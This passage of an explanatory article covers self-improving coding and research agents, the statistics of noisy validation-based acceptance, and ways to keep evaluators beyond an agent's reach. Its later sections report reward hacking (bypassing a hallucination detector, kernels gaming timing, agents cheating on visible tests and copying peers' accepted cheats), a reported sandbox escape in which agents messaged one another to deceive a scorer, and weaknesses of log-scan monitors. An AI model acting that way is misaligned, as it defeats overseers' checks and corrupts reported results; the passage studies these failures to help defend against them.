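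Tests under new conditions give better evidence that the agents really improved. The SWE-bench run used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced it, the original agent solved 19.0% of the tasks and the best evolved agent solved 59.5%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about double the original agent's score. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, a modest gain over the original agent's 20.0%.

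A human developer might make many of these changes. The agent became able to view selected lines and replace a specific piece of text, and it learned to make several attempts and have a language model choose the best. The archive's rules, the selection of parents and the underlying language model stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues ran everything in sandboxes (isolated environments with restricted access), set time limits, monitored the code changes, and did not use the resulting agents for real software development.

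### AIDE² rewrites a research agent

AIDE², the Weco system that accepted seven of 99 rewrites in an eight-day run, has two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on a task such as training a more accurate model. It sees a public score after each attempt and stops when it has spent a fixed sum of money. It then submits one solution, which the evaluator scores on private data. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code.

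Srikanth and colleagues grade a research agent a by its average private score over T tasks:

g(a) = (r<sub>1</sub> + r<sub>2</sub> + … + r<sub>T</sub>) / T

Here r<sub>t</sub> is the private score on task t, averaged over several runs. Acceptance is still greedy, but the rule is stricter than autoresearch's. The fixed budget stops an agent from beating the incumbent by using more resources, and the private data reveals rewrites that improve only the public score. About a quarter of the graded rewrites that were rejected had beaten the incumbent on the public score.

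Averaging over tasks and runs does not remove all the noise. The seven accepted rewrites raised the grade by 0.075 in total, an average of about 0.011 each. Srikanth and colleagues treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as noise, so some of the seven could well be false acceptances. Two other complete runs accepted two and four rewrites.

The researchers tested whether the rewrites helped overall by running the agents on four benchmarks that were not used in selection. Higher scores are better.

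| Benchmark | Starting agent | After step 47 | After step 85 (final) | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench: programming-contest problems | 1536 | 1713 | 1790 | 1511 |
| MLE-Bench: machine learning competitions | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench: machine learning research code | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2: weather forecasting | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

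The final agent beat the starting agent on all four, which is good evidence that the run as a whole made progress, but the evidence that individual steps helped is weaker. The system accepted two more rewrites after step 47, and only the ALE-Bench score clearly rose. The final agent scored about the same as the human-built one on FML-Bench, and the weather result is based on three runs per agent.

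Some of the changes are easy to understand. The starting agent always refined its best solution so far and repeated its entire history in every prompt. The final agent divides its effort among five styles of solution and reads a short summary instead, which made its prompts about 50 times smaller on two of the benchmarks. Other additions may do nothing. One rule is supposed to stop the agent from choosing a solution with a lucky score, but when the researchers replayed it over the held-out runs, it never changed a choice. Srikanth and colleagues don't know which parts of the final agent drive its performance. An accepted rewrite can therefore include useless code alongside the changes that raised its grade, and later reviewers have to read both.

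The rewriting also affected the evaluation. On one task, the private scoring script failed on every test case whenever a single case failed, and the final agent's code includes a patch that prevents this. The patch was helpful, but it means that the code under test could affect its own scoring, and a harmful patch might have had the same access.

People set the tasks, budgets and acceptance rule. They also chose Claude Opus 4.7 to write the rewrites and Gemini 3 Flash to run the research agents. The human-built agent in the table did all the rewriting, so the eight-day run improved its product, a research agent, rather than the rewriting agent itself.

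### Do the gains compound?

For gains to compound, a better agent must also be better at making the next improvement. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) suggest that better coding skills may help in later rounds of self-improvement, "hopefully compounding".

Autoresearch provides no evidence either way, because its agent never changes. AlphaEvolve feeds back into itself in two small ways. It evolves some of the instructions in its own prompts, and its results on matrix multiplication got worse when Novikov and colleagues turned this off. It also found a faster way to multiply matrices, which speeds up the training of Gemini, the model behind AlphaEvolve. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say each round of this feedback loop takes months. Cutting training time by 1% does not by itself make the next Gemini model better at proposing code.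 Even if every round saved another 1%, halving the training time would take 69 rounds, or about 17 years at one round every three months.

The Darwin Gödel Machine has the clearest positive result. Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent, rather than the evolved agents, made all the changes. Its scores rose at first but soon levelled off, and the full system did better on both benchmarks. This suggests that the evolved agents were better than the original at modifying agents.

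However, the original agent was deliberately crude. It could only overwrite whole files, so an agent with a precise editing tool had an obvious advantage when changing a codebase. AIDE²'s inconclusive test compared the improved agent with a human-built one that Weco had developed over two years. The improved agent reached its final level after about 20 steps and the human-built agent after about 40, but with three runs each, this difference could easily be chance. The researchers also didn't test the simple starting agent in the same role. The improved agent may well be a better improver than the agent it started from, even if it is no better than Weco's best agent.

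The two results are therefore compatible. A crude improver seems fairly easy to improve, but none of these four systems has shown that a strong one is. When Weco first published AIDE² in July 2026, Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026) announced "the first real evidence of self-improving AI". That is a fair description of an automated loop that repeatedly improved an agent's code, but it goes too far if it means that the improvements made further improvement easier.

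Choosing agents by benchmark score may hold back compounding improvement. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that solves coding tasks better will also modify itself better. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that this is not always true, and their system judges an agent by how well its descendants perform. This makes it harder to decide whether to accept a change, because its value may only become clear several rounds later.

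A fixed benchmark also limits improvement, which slows or stalls once an agent has learned everything the benchmark can distinguish, according to *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026). The Cambridge researchers and their collaborators propose letting the evaluators evolve along with the agents. That might sustain improvement, but scores from different rounds would no longer measure quite the same thing, and people would lose the fixed evaluator that all four of these systems were built around.

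## Validation scores as the acceptance rule

Nearly all the systems described so far judge a change by its score on validation data, and a search usually reuses the same data for every candidate. Even in a comparison of three learning rates for a spam filter, the top score could be due to chance. The effect of chance is larger when a search compares hundreds of candidates, and it is easy to calculate.

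### The best of many noisy scores

Suppose a company trains a classifier to sort support requests into urgent and not urgent. The classifier gets 80% of requests right, and the validation set holds 1,000 requests. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the score, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.013

or about 1.3 percentage points. Now the company tries 100 settings that all have a true accuracy of 80%, and their chance errors are independent. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.5 standard errors above the average, so the winner scores about 83.2%. On new requests it falls back to 80%.

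| Equally good candidates | How much better the best one looks than it is |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 10 | 1.9 points |
| 100 | 3.2 points |
| 1,000 | 4.1 points |

An inflated score does harm when it leads the company to accept a candidate that is worse than the incumbent. Suppose the incumbent's true accuracy is 80% and that of all 100 candidates is 79%. The highest validation score among the candidates will be about 82.2%, so greedy acceptance will usually replace the incumbent. The company then loses one percentage point of accuracy but records a gain of about two.

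More validation data helps, but slowly. Halving the standard error takes four times as many examples.

### Shared errors, cross-validation and reshuffled splits

Real candidates make many of the same mistakes because they are trained on the same data and scored on the same validation examples. Two classifiers with 80% accuracy and independent errors would disagree on 32% of requests. If they disagree on only 6%, the other 94% can't affect the difference between their scores, and the chance error in that difference falls from 1.8 points to 0.8. With 100 candidates this similar to one another, the best looks about 1.4 points better than it is, instead of 3.2. An unusually easy validation set still raises every score, but by similar amounts, so the ranking mostly stays the same.

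Cross-validation reduces the noise by using more of the data for validation. In five-fold cross-validation, the company divides its data into five parts and trains each candidate five times, each time holding out a different part for validation. If it has 1,000 labelled requests, a single 20% split validates on 200, with a standard error of 2.8 points. Five-fold cross-validation uses all 1,000 and reduces the standard error to about 1.3 points, but requires five times as much training.

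Cross-validation makes the choice between candidate changes more reliable, but the winner's score is still the best of many. Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* that ordinary cross-validation no longer guarantees an unbiased estimate once someone has used it for tuning. They add that people often tune without realising it, for example by trying a few ways of filling in missing values and keeping the one that scores best. An agent that rewrites data-handling code tunes in the same way on a larger scale.

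Another option is to draw a new random split for every candidate. Nagler, Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization*, found that this often improves the final choice, even though it gives up the benefit of comparing candidates on the same examples. A fixed split may happen to contain examples that count against every setting near the best one, which leads the search to a worse setting. With new splits, at least some of the good settings are scored on examples that don't count against them.

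Whether this hedge pays off depends on the problem. Nagler and colleagues model the measured loss of a setting λ as its true loss plus noise:

measured loss(λ) = μ(λ) + ε(λ)

With a 20% validation split, reshuffling cuts the correlation between the noise terms of two settings to a fifth of its former value. If the noise was strongly correlated to begin with, the measured losses were close to the true losses shifted by about the same amount, so reshuffling makes an almost correct ranking worse. It also can't help when the best setting is far better than the rest. It helps when many settings are about equally good and their noise is only weakly correlated. For cross-validation it should make almost no difference, because every example is used for validation exactly once either way.

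In Nagler and colleagues' experiments, a single reshuffled split often produced final models about as good as those from five-fold cross-validation, with much less computation. They also reviewed tutorials and examples for standard tuning software and found that most use or recommend fixed splits.

### Overtuning

Schneider and colleagues use "overtuning" for the case where a search has moved on from a better incumbent to a worse one. If test(λ) is a setting's true error on new data and λ<sub>t</sub><sup>∗</sup> is again the incumbent after t trials, then overtuning is

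test(λ<sub>t</sub><sup>∗</sup>) − min test(λ<sub>s</sub><sup>∗</sup>), over all s ≤ t

Suppose the default setting has a true error of 6%, the best incumbent of the run has 5%, and the final incumbent has 5.3%. Overtuning is then 0.3 points. The search could have reduced the error by one point, so relative overtuning is 0.3 divided by 1, or 0.3. If the final incumbent had a true error of 6.2%, relative overtuning would be 1.2, and the company would have done better to keep the default setting. The run's log would show only improvement in both cases, because the validation error can only fall from one incumbent to the next.

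Schneider and colleagues distinguish this from a gap between validation and test scores, which is normal after selection and harmless if the chosen setting is still the best one available.

In seven published collections of tuning runs, about 60% of the runs showed no overtuning, and another 10% lost less than a tenth of the possible gain. In about 10%, overtuning was severe, meaning the run finished with a setting worse than its starting one. These shares exclude the roughly 38.5% of all runs in which no incumbent improved on the starting setting by at least 0.001 on test data, on a scale from 0 to 1. Those runs had hardly anything to gain from tuning. One collection showed almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the runs showed some and more than 15% showed the severe kind.

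To see which remedies work, Schneider and colleagues fitted statistical models to 14,400 runs from the reshuffling experiments. Each run tried 500 random settings on a dataset of 500, 1,000 or 5,000 examples.

| Change | Effect on the odds of any overtuning |
|---|---|
| Five-fold cross-validation instead of a single split | 25% lower |
| Five-fold cross-validation repeated five times | 38% lower |
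| 5,000 examples instead of 500 | 47% lower |
| CatBoost, a flexible ensemble of decision trees, instead of a simple linear model | Five times higher |

Longer searches also made overtuning more likely, though the effect levelled off. Methods that propose settings based on past trials overtuned slightly more often than random search, but by smaller amounts. Stopping the search early helped a little. Reshuffling made things slightly worse overall but clearly better in one setting, a single split scored by ROC AUC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones.

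An earlier study that Schneider and colleagues cite found that choosing the final setting on a separate set of data led to worse models, because it left less data for the search. The remedies with the best support therefore require more computation. Five-fold cross-validation repeated five times means training every candidate 25 times, which is reasonable for a small table of data but impractical for a large neural network.

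### Noise in architecture search

Architecture search has the same problem, but its candidates take more computing to train, so researchers have often trained each one only once or only in part. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) checked how much the field's elaborate search methods added. They ran random search with about as much computing as DARTS uses, stopping weak candidates early.

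On CIFAR-10, random search found a network with a test error of 2.85%, compared with a published 2.89% for ENAS, a leading method. On a standard text benchmark, random search reached a perplexity of 56.4 and ENAS 56.3 (lower perplexity means the model predicts text better). DARTS did better on both, but by less than earlier comparisons with random search had suggested. A version of random search that shared weights between candidates roughly matched DARTS on CIFAR-10 and set a new record for architecture search on the text benchmark.

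If random choice does nearly as well as a sophisticated method, a high final score is weak evidence that the method proposed good changes.

Li and Talwalkar also examined 12 papers on new search methods from leading conferences in 2018 and 2019 and found that none was exactly reproducible. Six had no public code for the search, and the other six had no published random seeds. All but two reported only the best architecture found, presumably from a single search. When Li and Talwalkar repeated their own weight-sharing search with different seeds, the results differed by amounts they call non-trivial. If a new method beats an old one in a single run of each, the difference may therefore be due to the seeds.

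Weight sharing adds another source of error, because the user will train the chosen architecture on its own, without shared weights. The shared-weight score is useful only if it ranks architectures in roughly the same order as full training would. Li and Talwalkar describe these scores as less faithful to true performance, although an earlier study had shown that well-trained shared weights can be used to distinguish good architectures from poor ones. Distinguishing between two good architectures is harder, and that comparison decides the outcome late in a search.

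### Why old benchmarks have held up

Public machine learning benchmarks have held up surprisingly well, given that thousands of researchers have tuned their models against the same few test sets for years. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) recounts the main evidence, which dates from 2019. Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original procedures. Models were noticeably less accurate on the new images, but those that did better on the old test set mostly did better on the new one too. Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, where participants see public scores throughout and the final ranking uses separate data. They found little sign of substantial overfitting.

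These findings can be reconciled with overtuning. The benchmark studies mostly concern test sets with thousands of examples, while overtuning is worst with a few hundred. The drop in accuracy on new images need not harm the models' ranking. Competing models also tend to make similar predictions, so most of their chance errors cancel when their scores are compared. Finally, a search has less opportunity to exploit the test set when a task has many classes than when it has two.

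Bertran and colleagues propose as a further explanation that successful strategies are short. A researcher may look at hundreds of scores but usually ends up with a brief recipe, such as a kind of network, an optimiser and a schedule. A recipe that short can encode little about the quirks of a particular validation set.

They tested the idea on AI research agents, which have the advantage that a fresh copy remembers nothing. One agent, the explorer, edits a training program and receives a validation score for each model, but cannot see the validation data. A second agent condenses the explorer's strategy into a message of at most 32 or 64 tokens. A fresh agent, the reproducer, then builds a model using only the message and the training data. All three run on Anthropic's Claude Opus.

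The eight datasets ranged from census records to photographs and text. The explorers' scores on validation data stayed close to their scores on further held-out data throughout. Each new best model counted as a checkpoint, and with 32-token messages the reproducers matched or came within 5% of the explorer's validation result at 38 of 41 checkpoints. With an empty message, they did about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the messages conveyed real information. One recipe for a language model survived compression to 16 tokens, but at eight it lost details such as the batch size.

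The 5% tolerance is loose. For a model with 94% accuracy it amounts to 4.7 points, so a reproducer could miss every small refinement the explorer had made and still pass. The experiment is evidence that the large gains were real, but much weaker evidence for gains of half a point.

### A certificate from yes-or-no answers

Bertran and colleagues also tested explorers that learned, after each submission, only whether the new model had beaten the best one so far. On held-out data from all eight datasets, these explorers matched or slightly outperformed those that saw full scores. The agents apparently made little use of the exact scores.

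This restriction makes it possible to count the different models the validation data could have led to. If the training data and the agent's random choices are fixed in advance, everything the agent does depends only on the sequence of yes-or-no answers. Suppose the agent may make 50 submissions and has just made its seventh improvement. The first submission always counts as an improvement, and the other six improvements can fall anywhere among the remaining 49 submissions. That gives about 14 million possible sequences, so the agent could have arrived at no more than that many different models.

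Each of these models is fixed before anyone looks at the validation data, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to each one separately. Adding up the error probabilities covers them all, including the model the agent actually produced. The true accuracy then lies within

√(ln(2N/δ) / 2n)

of the validation accuracy, where N is the number of possible sequences, n is the number of validation examples, and δ is the error probability allotted to that improvement. With 5,000 examples and a total error probability of 5% shared equally among seven improvements, the margin is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 points for the seventh. Going from one possible model to 14 million only doubles the margin, because N appears inside a logarithm.

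A sharper version for classification gives an even narrower interval. For the final CIFAR-10 model, which scored 93.9%, it runs from 2.5 points below that score to 2.0 points above. On the five classification datasets, validation and held-out accuracy actually differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points.

This is a full statistical certificate, and it covers an agent that writes free-form code. However, it certifies the accuracy of each new best model, so it establishes progress only when two models' intervals don't overlap. Large steps can meet that condition, but most single refinements are too small. Under the basic formula, narrowing the seventh model's margin to half a point would take about 440,000 validation examples.

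The certificate also requires that someone set the limits on submissions and improvements before the run, and that the validation examples be a fair sample of the cases that matter. The yes-or-no answers must be the agent's only source of information about the validation data. This condition fails if the validation data come from a public benchmark that the language model saw during training. Bertran and colleagues consider this unlikely to explain their results but don't rule it out.

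### When agents do overfit

The same agents overfitted badly when Bertran and colleagues told them to maximise validation accuracy "at all costs" and gave them the validation examples and labels. On several tasks, the researchers also shrank the validation set, in one case from 5,000 images to 200, or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one. The agents had typically trained on the validation data.

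At each of these 38 checkpoints, reproducers working from 128-token messages failed to match the inflated result. They also failed to match the result at six of the 64 others. Compression could serve as a test for overfitting when no untouched data is left. It worked on crude cases, but subtler ones may be harder to catch. The experiment doesn't show how much the instructions mattered, because the access and often the data changed at the same time. For example, an agent that sees only scores can't train on the validation examples, whatever its instructions.

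Letting agents see only scores is not always a sufficient safeguard when data is scarce. In *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents improve models for 36 drug-related prediction tasks, many with little data. In each trial, the agents could make only one of three changes: change how the models represented molecules, rewrite the model code or bring in outside data. After each search, the researchers froze the chosen version, retrained it and scored it once on test data whose labels the agents had never seen.

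On one group of 22 tasks, the best rewrite of the model code improved on the baseline by 4.1% in validation but only 0.3% on the test. On another group of four tasks, adding outside data improved results by 2.2% in validation but worsened them by 1.9% on the test. Ning and colleagues attribute the first result to chance in selection and the second to differences between the outside data and the test data. Other gains carried over to the test. When they used validation results to pick the most promising kind of change for each task, the average test gains in the three groups of tasks were 1.3%, 1.1% and 4.2%.

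Ning and colleagues call the final check "certification." A single test score does not by itself bound the probability of error, but it did show that two gains measured on the validation data were wrong, and it requires almost no extra resources.

In *MAGNET*, Kim and Park (2026) describe an automated research system at their company, Holo Studio. The system uses the same evaluation set to find errors, choose models and decide when to stop. To build a video safety classifier, it tried about 5,000 configurations on 592 videos. The last improvement it recorded raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe videos, from 0.9849 to 0.9851. The new version caught one more unsafe video and wrongly flagged two more safe ones. Kim and Park acknowledge the risk of overfitting and ran extra checks, such as leaving out one type of video at a time. Those checks used the same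 592 videos, so they can't fully correct for overfitting from choosing among thousands of configurations.

### The reusable holdout

Two methods from 2015 let a search consult the same validation data many times while limiting what it can learn from the answers. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed the reusable holdout, whose main algorithm they call Thresholdout. It stands between the searcher and the held-out data and has a fixed budget of corrections. For each model the searcher submits, it does the following:

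1. Compute the model's accuracy on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. Compare the difference with a threshold, such as four points, after adding a little random noise.
3. If the difference is below the threshold, return the training accuracy. The searcher learns only that the two figures are close.
4. If it is above, return the held-out accuracy with some noise added, and reduce the budget by one.
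5. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a set of techniques for publishing statistics that barely depend on any one person's data. Here it makes the answers barely depend on any single held-out example, so a searcher can't gradually fit a model to the held-out set. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of that set, as long as few of them concern overfitted models.

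Dwork and colleagues used random data to show the danger of selecting and evaluating a model on the same held-out set. They generated 10,000 training and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could be more than 50% accurate on new data. A simulated analyst selected 500 attributes that seemed to correlate with the label in both sets and combined them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out set. When the analyst accessed the held-out set only through Thresholdout, the accuracy estimate was correct.

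That experiment used far less noise than the proof requires. Under the published formula, answering 100 questions with a tolerance of five points, a 5% risk of error and a budget of one correction would require about 5.5 million held-out examples. Dwork and colleagues note that the values in their proof are not intended for direct use. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also points out that the number of bad hypotheses the method can handle is at most on the order of the square of the number of held-out examples. An automated search that keeps submitting overfitted models would use up its correction budget and get no more answers.

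### The Ladder

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) introduces a simpler method for competition leaderboards. The leaderboard stores the best error so far and reveals a new one only if it is lower by at least a set margin. Suppose the best error is 20% and the margin is one point. If a submission has an error of 19.5%, the leaderboard still reports 20%. A submission with an error of 18.7% becomes the new best and is reported as 19%, rounded to the nearest point. Participants therefore can't see small lucky gains or build on them.

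Blum and Hardt describe an attack in which a participant submits many lists of random yes-or-no labels, keeps those that score above 50%, and then submits the majority vote of the kept lists. Each kept list agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these slight agreements. The final entry climbs an ordinary leaderboard although it is no better than guessing on other data. Its false advantage grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so four times as many submissions double it. Under the Ladder, the error in the best score grows very slowly, at most with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions.

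The Ladder's guarantee depends on the searcher having only one running best score. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Agents that each receive their own Ladder scores and share what they learn would presumably weaken the guarantee in the same way.

Blum and Hardt also offer a version that computes its margin automatically as one standard error of the difference between the new model and the best one. This is roughly a significance test at the 15% level, with no correction for the number of tests, and they describe it as a heuristic. When they used it to rescore 1,785 submissions from a finished Kaggle competition, the ranking hardly changed.

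They suggest that the Ladder may also explain why reusing held-out data often does so little harm. Someone who uses the data only to check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best is following the Ladder without knowing it. Greedy acceptance is similar, but it accepts any improvement, however small, and agents usually see every score in full, including those of rejected candidates.

In 2015, Blum and Hardt left a trial in a real competition to future work. Bertran and colleagues used a yes-or-no version of the idea in an agent's loop, but only in a research experiment. Hiding the scores would be a small change to the evaluator for a system that already follows a greedy rule, and it did not reduce performance in those experiments. But it gives no protection if the agent can open the validation file or edit the program that compares the scores.

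## Tests, sandboxes and evaluators the system cannot edit

Comparing two scores is useful only if the candidate runs, does its job and can't alter the comparison. Systems that edit code therefore run engineering checks before they adopt an edit, and the more careful ones keep the evaluator where the edited code can't reach it.

### Checks before adoption

Suppose an agent rewrites the code that turns the spam-filter company's emails into numbers, so that training finishes sooner. Before it compares accuracy, the company might ask four questions:

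1. Does the new code run? It should process ten emails without crashing.
2. Are its outputs correct? On 300 saved emails it should produce the same numbers as the old code, apart from tiny rounding differences.
3. Do earlier tasks still pass? Regression tests check that things which worked before the edit, such as emails with attachments, still work.
4. Does it stay within its limits? The system stops any run that takes over an hour or uses too much memory.

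If the 300 emails are a random sample and all of them pass, the company can be 95% confident that the new code fails on fewer than 1% of similar emails. It learns nothing about kinds of email that the sample doesn't represent.

The company learns little from the first question alone. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) shows this in an experiment where a language model solves a batch of tasks and then rewrites its own harness, meaning the prompts, tools and control code around it. The harness starts as 49 lines of Python. The system adopts the new version if the edit touches only the harness, changes more than the agent's notes, stays within a limit on added lines, and completes one task with a mock model in place of the real one. If the edit fails any of these checks, the system keeps the old version and tries again, but it never compares the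 two versions' scores.

After five rounds, the harnesses written by GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored about five points higher than the starting harness on held-out tasks, while the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna's harness scored 9.2 points lower. Luna had added a routine for shortening long conversations that could delete the user's requests, which made runs longer. Luna treated the extra length as pointless repetition and cut the retained history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000 over three rounds. The share of runs that hit the time limit rose from 6% to 31%. All of these versions passed because the check required only that they run. Xu lists the missing comparison as a drawback and says the framework still lacks an affordable way to validate each update.

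### A test suite covers only what it tests

A later stage of the same experiment shows why passing old tests can't rule out damage elsewhere. GPT-5.6 Sol edited its harness for two more rounds, using mostly tasks from a new benchmark. Each batch also included 20 tasks the model had already solved, four from each of five earlier benchmarks. In the last round, the model added a rule that made one category of tasks in GAIA2, one of the earlier benchmarks, impossible to complete. None of the 20 previously solved tasks belonged to that category. The GAIA2 score fell from 47 to 38.

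The old tasks ran before the edit to show the model what already worked, so they were not strictly regression tests. Rerunning the same 20 after the edit would not have exposed the problem either. An even spread gives four GAIA2 tasks per batch. If the broken category made up a fifth of GAIA2, four random tasks would miss it 41% of the time. Twenty GAIA2 tasks would miss it only about 1% of the time, but an edit could still break a rarer category unnoticed.

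The survey *Code as Agent Harness*, by Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), lists improving a harness without regressions among the field's open problems.

### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

Fu and colleagues count sandboxes, validators and permission boundaries as parts of the harness. An agent that may edit its whole harness could therefore edit its own safeguards, unless someone puts them where the agent can't edit them. Developers can do this in several ways, and most systems combine them.

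| Measure | How it works | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only files | The operating system refuses changes to the evaluator's code and data | The agent may still be able to read the answers |
| Isolated execution, or a sandbox | Edited code runs in a separate environment with little or no network access | A fault or a wrong setting gives the code more access than intended |
| Hidden test cases | The cases that decide acceptance stay where the agent can't read them | The hidden cases may have the same gaps as the visible ones |
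| Whitelisted components | The system accepts edits only to listed files or through listed commands | A listed file may affect more than people expected |
| Scans of run logs | A program or another model searches the record of a run for cheating | The scan may miss cheating, and it often comes after the event |

Sandboxes are software and sometimes fail, so how far they can be trusted depends on how they have been configured and tested. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped an offline sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

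Log scans can miss cheating. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to read the full record of each run and label any cheating. The institute checked this monitor against examples that people had identified by hand to estimate how many it misses, but still treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds. A clean scan is therefore weaker evidence that an agent didn't cheat than a permission setting that kept it from opening the relevant file.

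### Permissions and instructions

People often describe an evaluator as "off limits" without saying whether permissions prevent the model from editing it or the prompt only includes an instruction not to. An instruction protects the evaluator only if the model follows it, whereas permissions block edits whatever the model tries, as long as the software that enforces them works.

*BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of cheating on machine learning tasks, protects its evaluator with a technical barrier but its test answers only with instructions. The agent edits a solution file, and a read-only evaluator scores its predictions on a public test set. The agent also has the correct answers for that test set, which the instructions forbid it to use directly. Each agent attempts 180 tasks under two conditions, once with a prompt that only asks for a high score and once with an added rule against shortcuts.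 Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, uses a similar design for command-line tasks. He plants shortcuts that a program can detect and varies how much the prompt reveals about them, to see whether a warning also prevents shortcuts that its writer did not foresee.

Autoresearch relies on an instruction alone. That may be fine for one researcher who reads the edits in the morning, but the risk grows with the number of unread edits.

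The wording of instructions can also make cheating more likely. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before they had seen any other agent's work, 33% cheated. A hidden test could have stopped the system from adopting the result, though it would not have stopped the agents from trying.

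### Two designs from 2026

Xu lets the agent change any file in its harness and puts every safeguard outside it. A fixed interface calls the model, executes its commands and records the run. The agent works in an isolated sandbox, and while rewriting the harness it can reach only a few sites, such as those that distribute software packages. When evaluating a harness, Xu adds the reference answers and grading tests to the environment only after the agent has finished, so the agent cannot read them while it works. A script then scans every run, other agents examine whatever it flags, and confirmed cheating scores zero. The reviewing agents confirmed no cheating in any of the reported evaluations. Xu still recommends reviewing the evolved code before using it.

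HASE, which Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving*, does allow edits to an evaluator, under stricter rules than for other edits. One fairly small language model both solves tasks and edits selected parts of its harness. Edits to prompts, memory and similar guidance compete on validation score. Edits to the evaluator go through a separate procedure:

1. A local evaluator, which the model may edit, scores every solution during training.
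2. At the end of each phase, the system sends some solutions to an outside evaluator that the model can't edit.
3. If the outside evaluator disagrees with the local score, the solution joins a list of mismatches.
4. The system accepts a patch to the local evaluator only if the patch resolves more of these mismatches and still handles a set of cases that worked before.

The model earns no reward for editing the evaluator when there is no mismatch, so it can't gain just by making the evaluator more lenient.

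Luo and colleagues tried this on a geometry problem, packing circles into a square, with a local evaluator that left out two of the problem's rules. The model soon produced a packing that scored 35.46 on the local evaluator and zero on the external one. A patch added the missing rules, and both evaluators then gave a score of 2.607. Later the model found a packing that passed only because the local evaluator was still less precise than the task required. A second patch fixed that, and the search then reached 2.636, which matches AlphaEvolve's result.

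Even when the local evaluator agrees with the outside one on every mismatch found so far, the two can still disagree on the next solution, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge and the second patch illustrates. Until someone finds a fault in the local evaluator, training rewards the invalid solutions it accepts. The method also assumes that the outside evaluator is always right. If that evaluator takes little compute to run, it would be simpler to use it for every solution and leave the local one out. HASE makes most sense when reliable feedback is scarce, such as from a leaderboard that allows few submissions. Otherwise, keeping the whole evaluator outside the editable code seems the safer default.

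### High scores without the intended result

Reward hacking means raising the measured score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. Code-writing optimisers have done this repeatedly. When the Darwin Gödel Machine's goal was to reduce hallucinations (made-up statements), it sometimes bypassed the detector instead of making its answers more accurate, according to *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, a Chinese overview of self-improving systems (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026).

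Automated GPU kernel writing has the same problem. A kernel is a small program that runs one operation on a graphics processor, and an optimiser usually scores it by timing it in isolation. Srikanth and colleagues also timed kernels written by their AIDE² research agents inside real training programs. They counted a kernel as reward hacking if it was more than 2% faster in isolation but crashed in training or kept less than half of its speedup there. This definition is based only on results, so it also includes genuine optimisations whose speedup doesn't carry over to training.

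According to Noqta, the rate was 63% for the starting agent, 34% for the final evolved agent and 42% for the human-built agent. Srikanth and colleagues used 38 pairs of kernel and training program, so these rates correspond to 24, 13 and 16 pairs. The fall from 24 to 13 is probably real, but the three-pair difference between the evolved and human-built agents could easily be due to chance.

Noqta attributes the fall in cheating to selection on private scores, since nobody had told the system to prevent cheating. This explanation is plausible, but the evolved agent had also acquired prompt instructions against overfitting, checks on its outputs and a filter for outlying measurements, so confirming it would require a run that selected on public scores. Even with private scoring, about a third of the kernels performed worse than their isolated timings had indicated.

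Correctness tests also help, but they miss many reward hacks. *Hungry Hungry Reward Hackers and How We Catch Them* examined solutions that models from the period of OpenAI's o3 wrote for GSO, a benchmark in which models speed up existing software. On average, 30% of solutions were reward hacks, and 18% of all solutions were hacks that passed the correctness tests, so the tests caught only about two in five hacks.

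Rejecting a cheat may not be enough if other agents can still see it. In one of Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected. When the record showed an accepted cheat, 94% did. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. Many self-improving systems show each new proposer the logs or code of earlier attempts, so their developers should probably remove detected cheats from that record as well as refuse to adopt them.

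### How much current models differ

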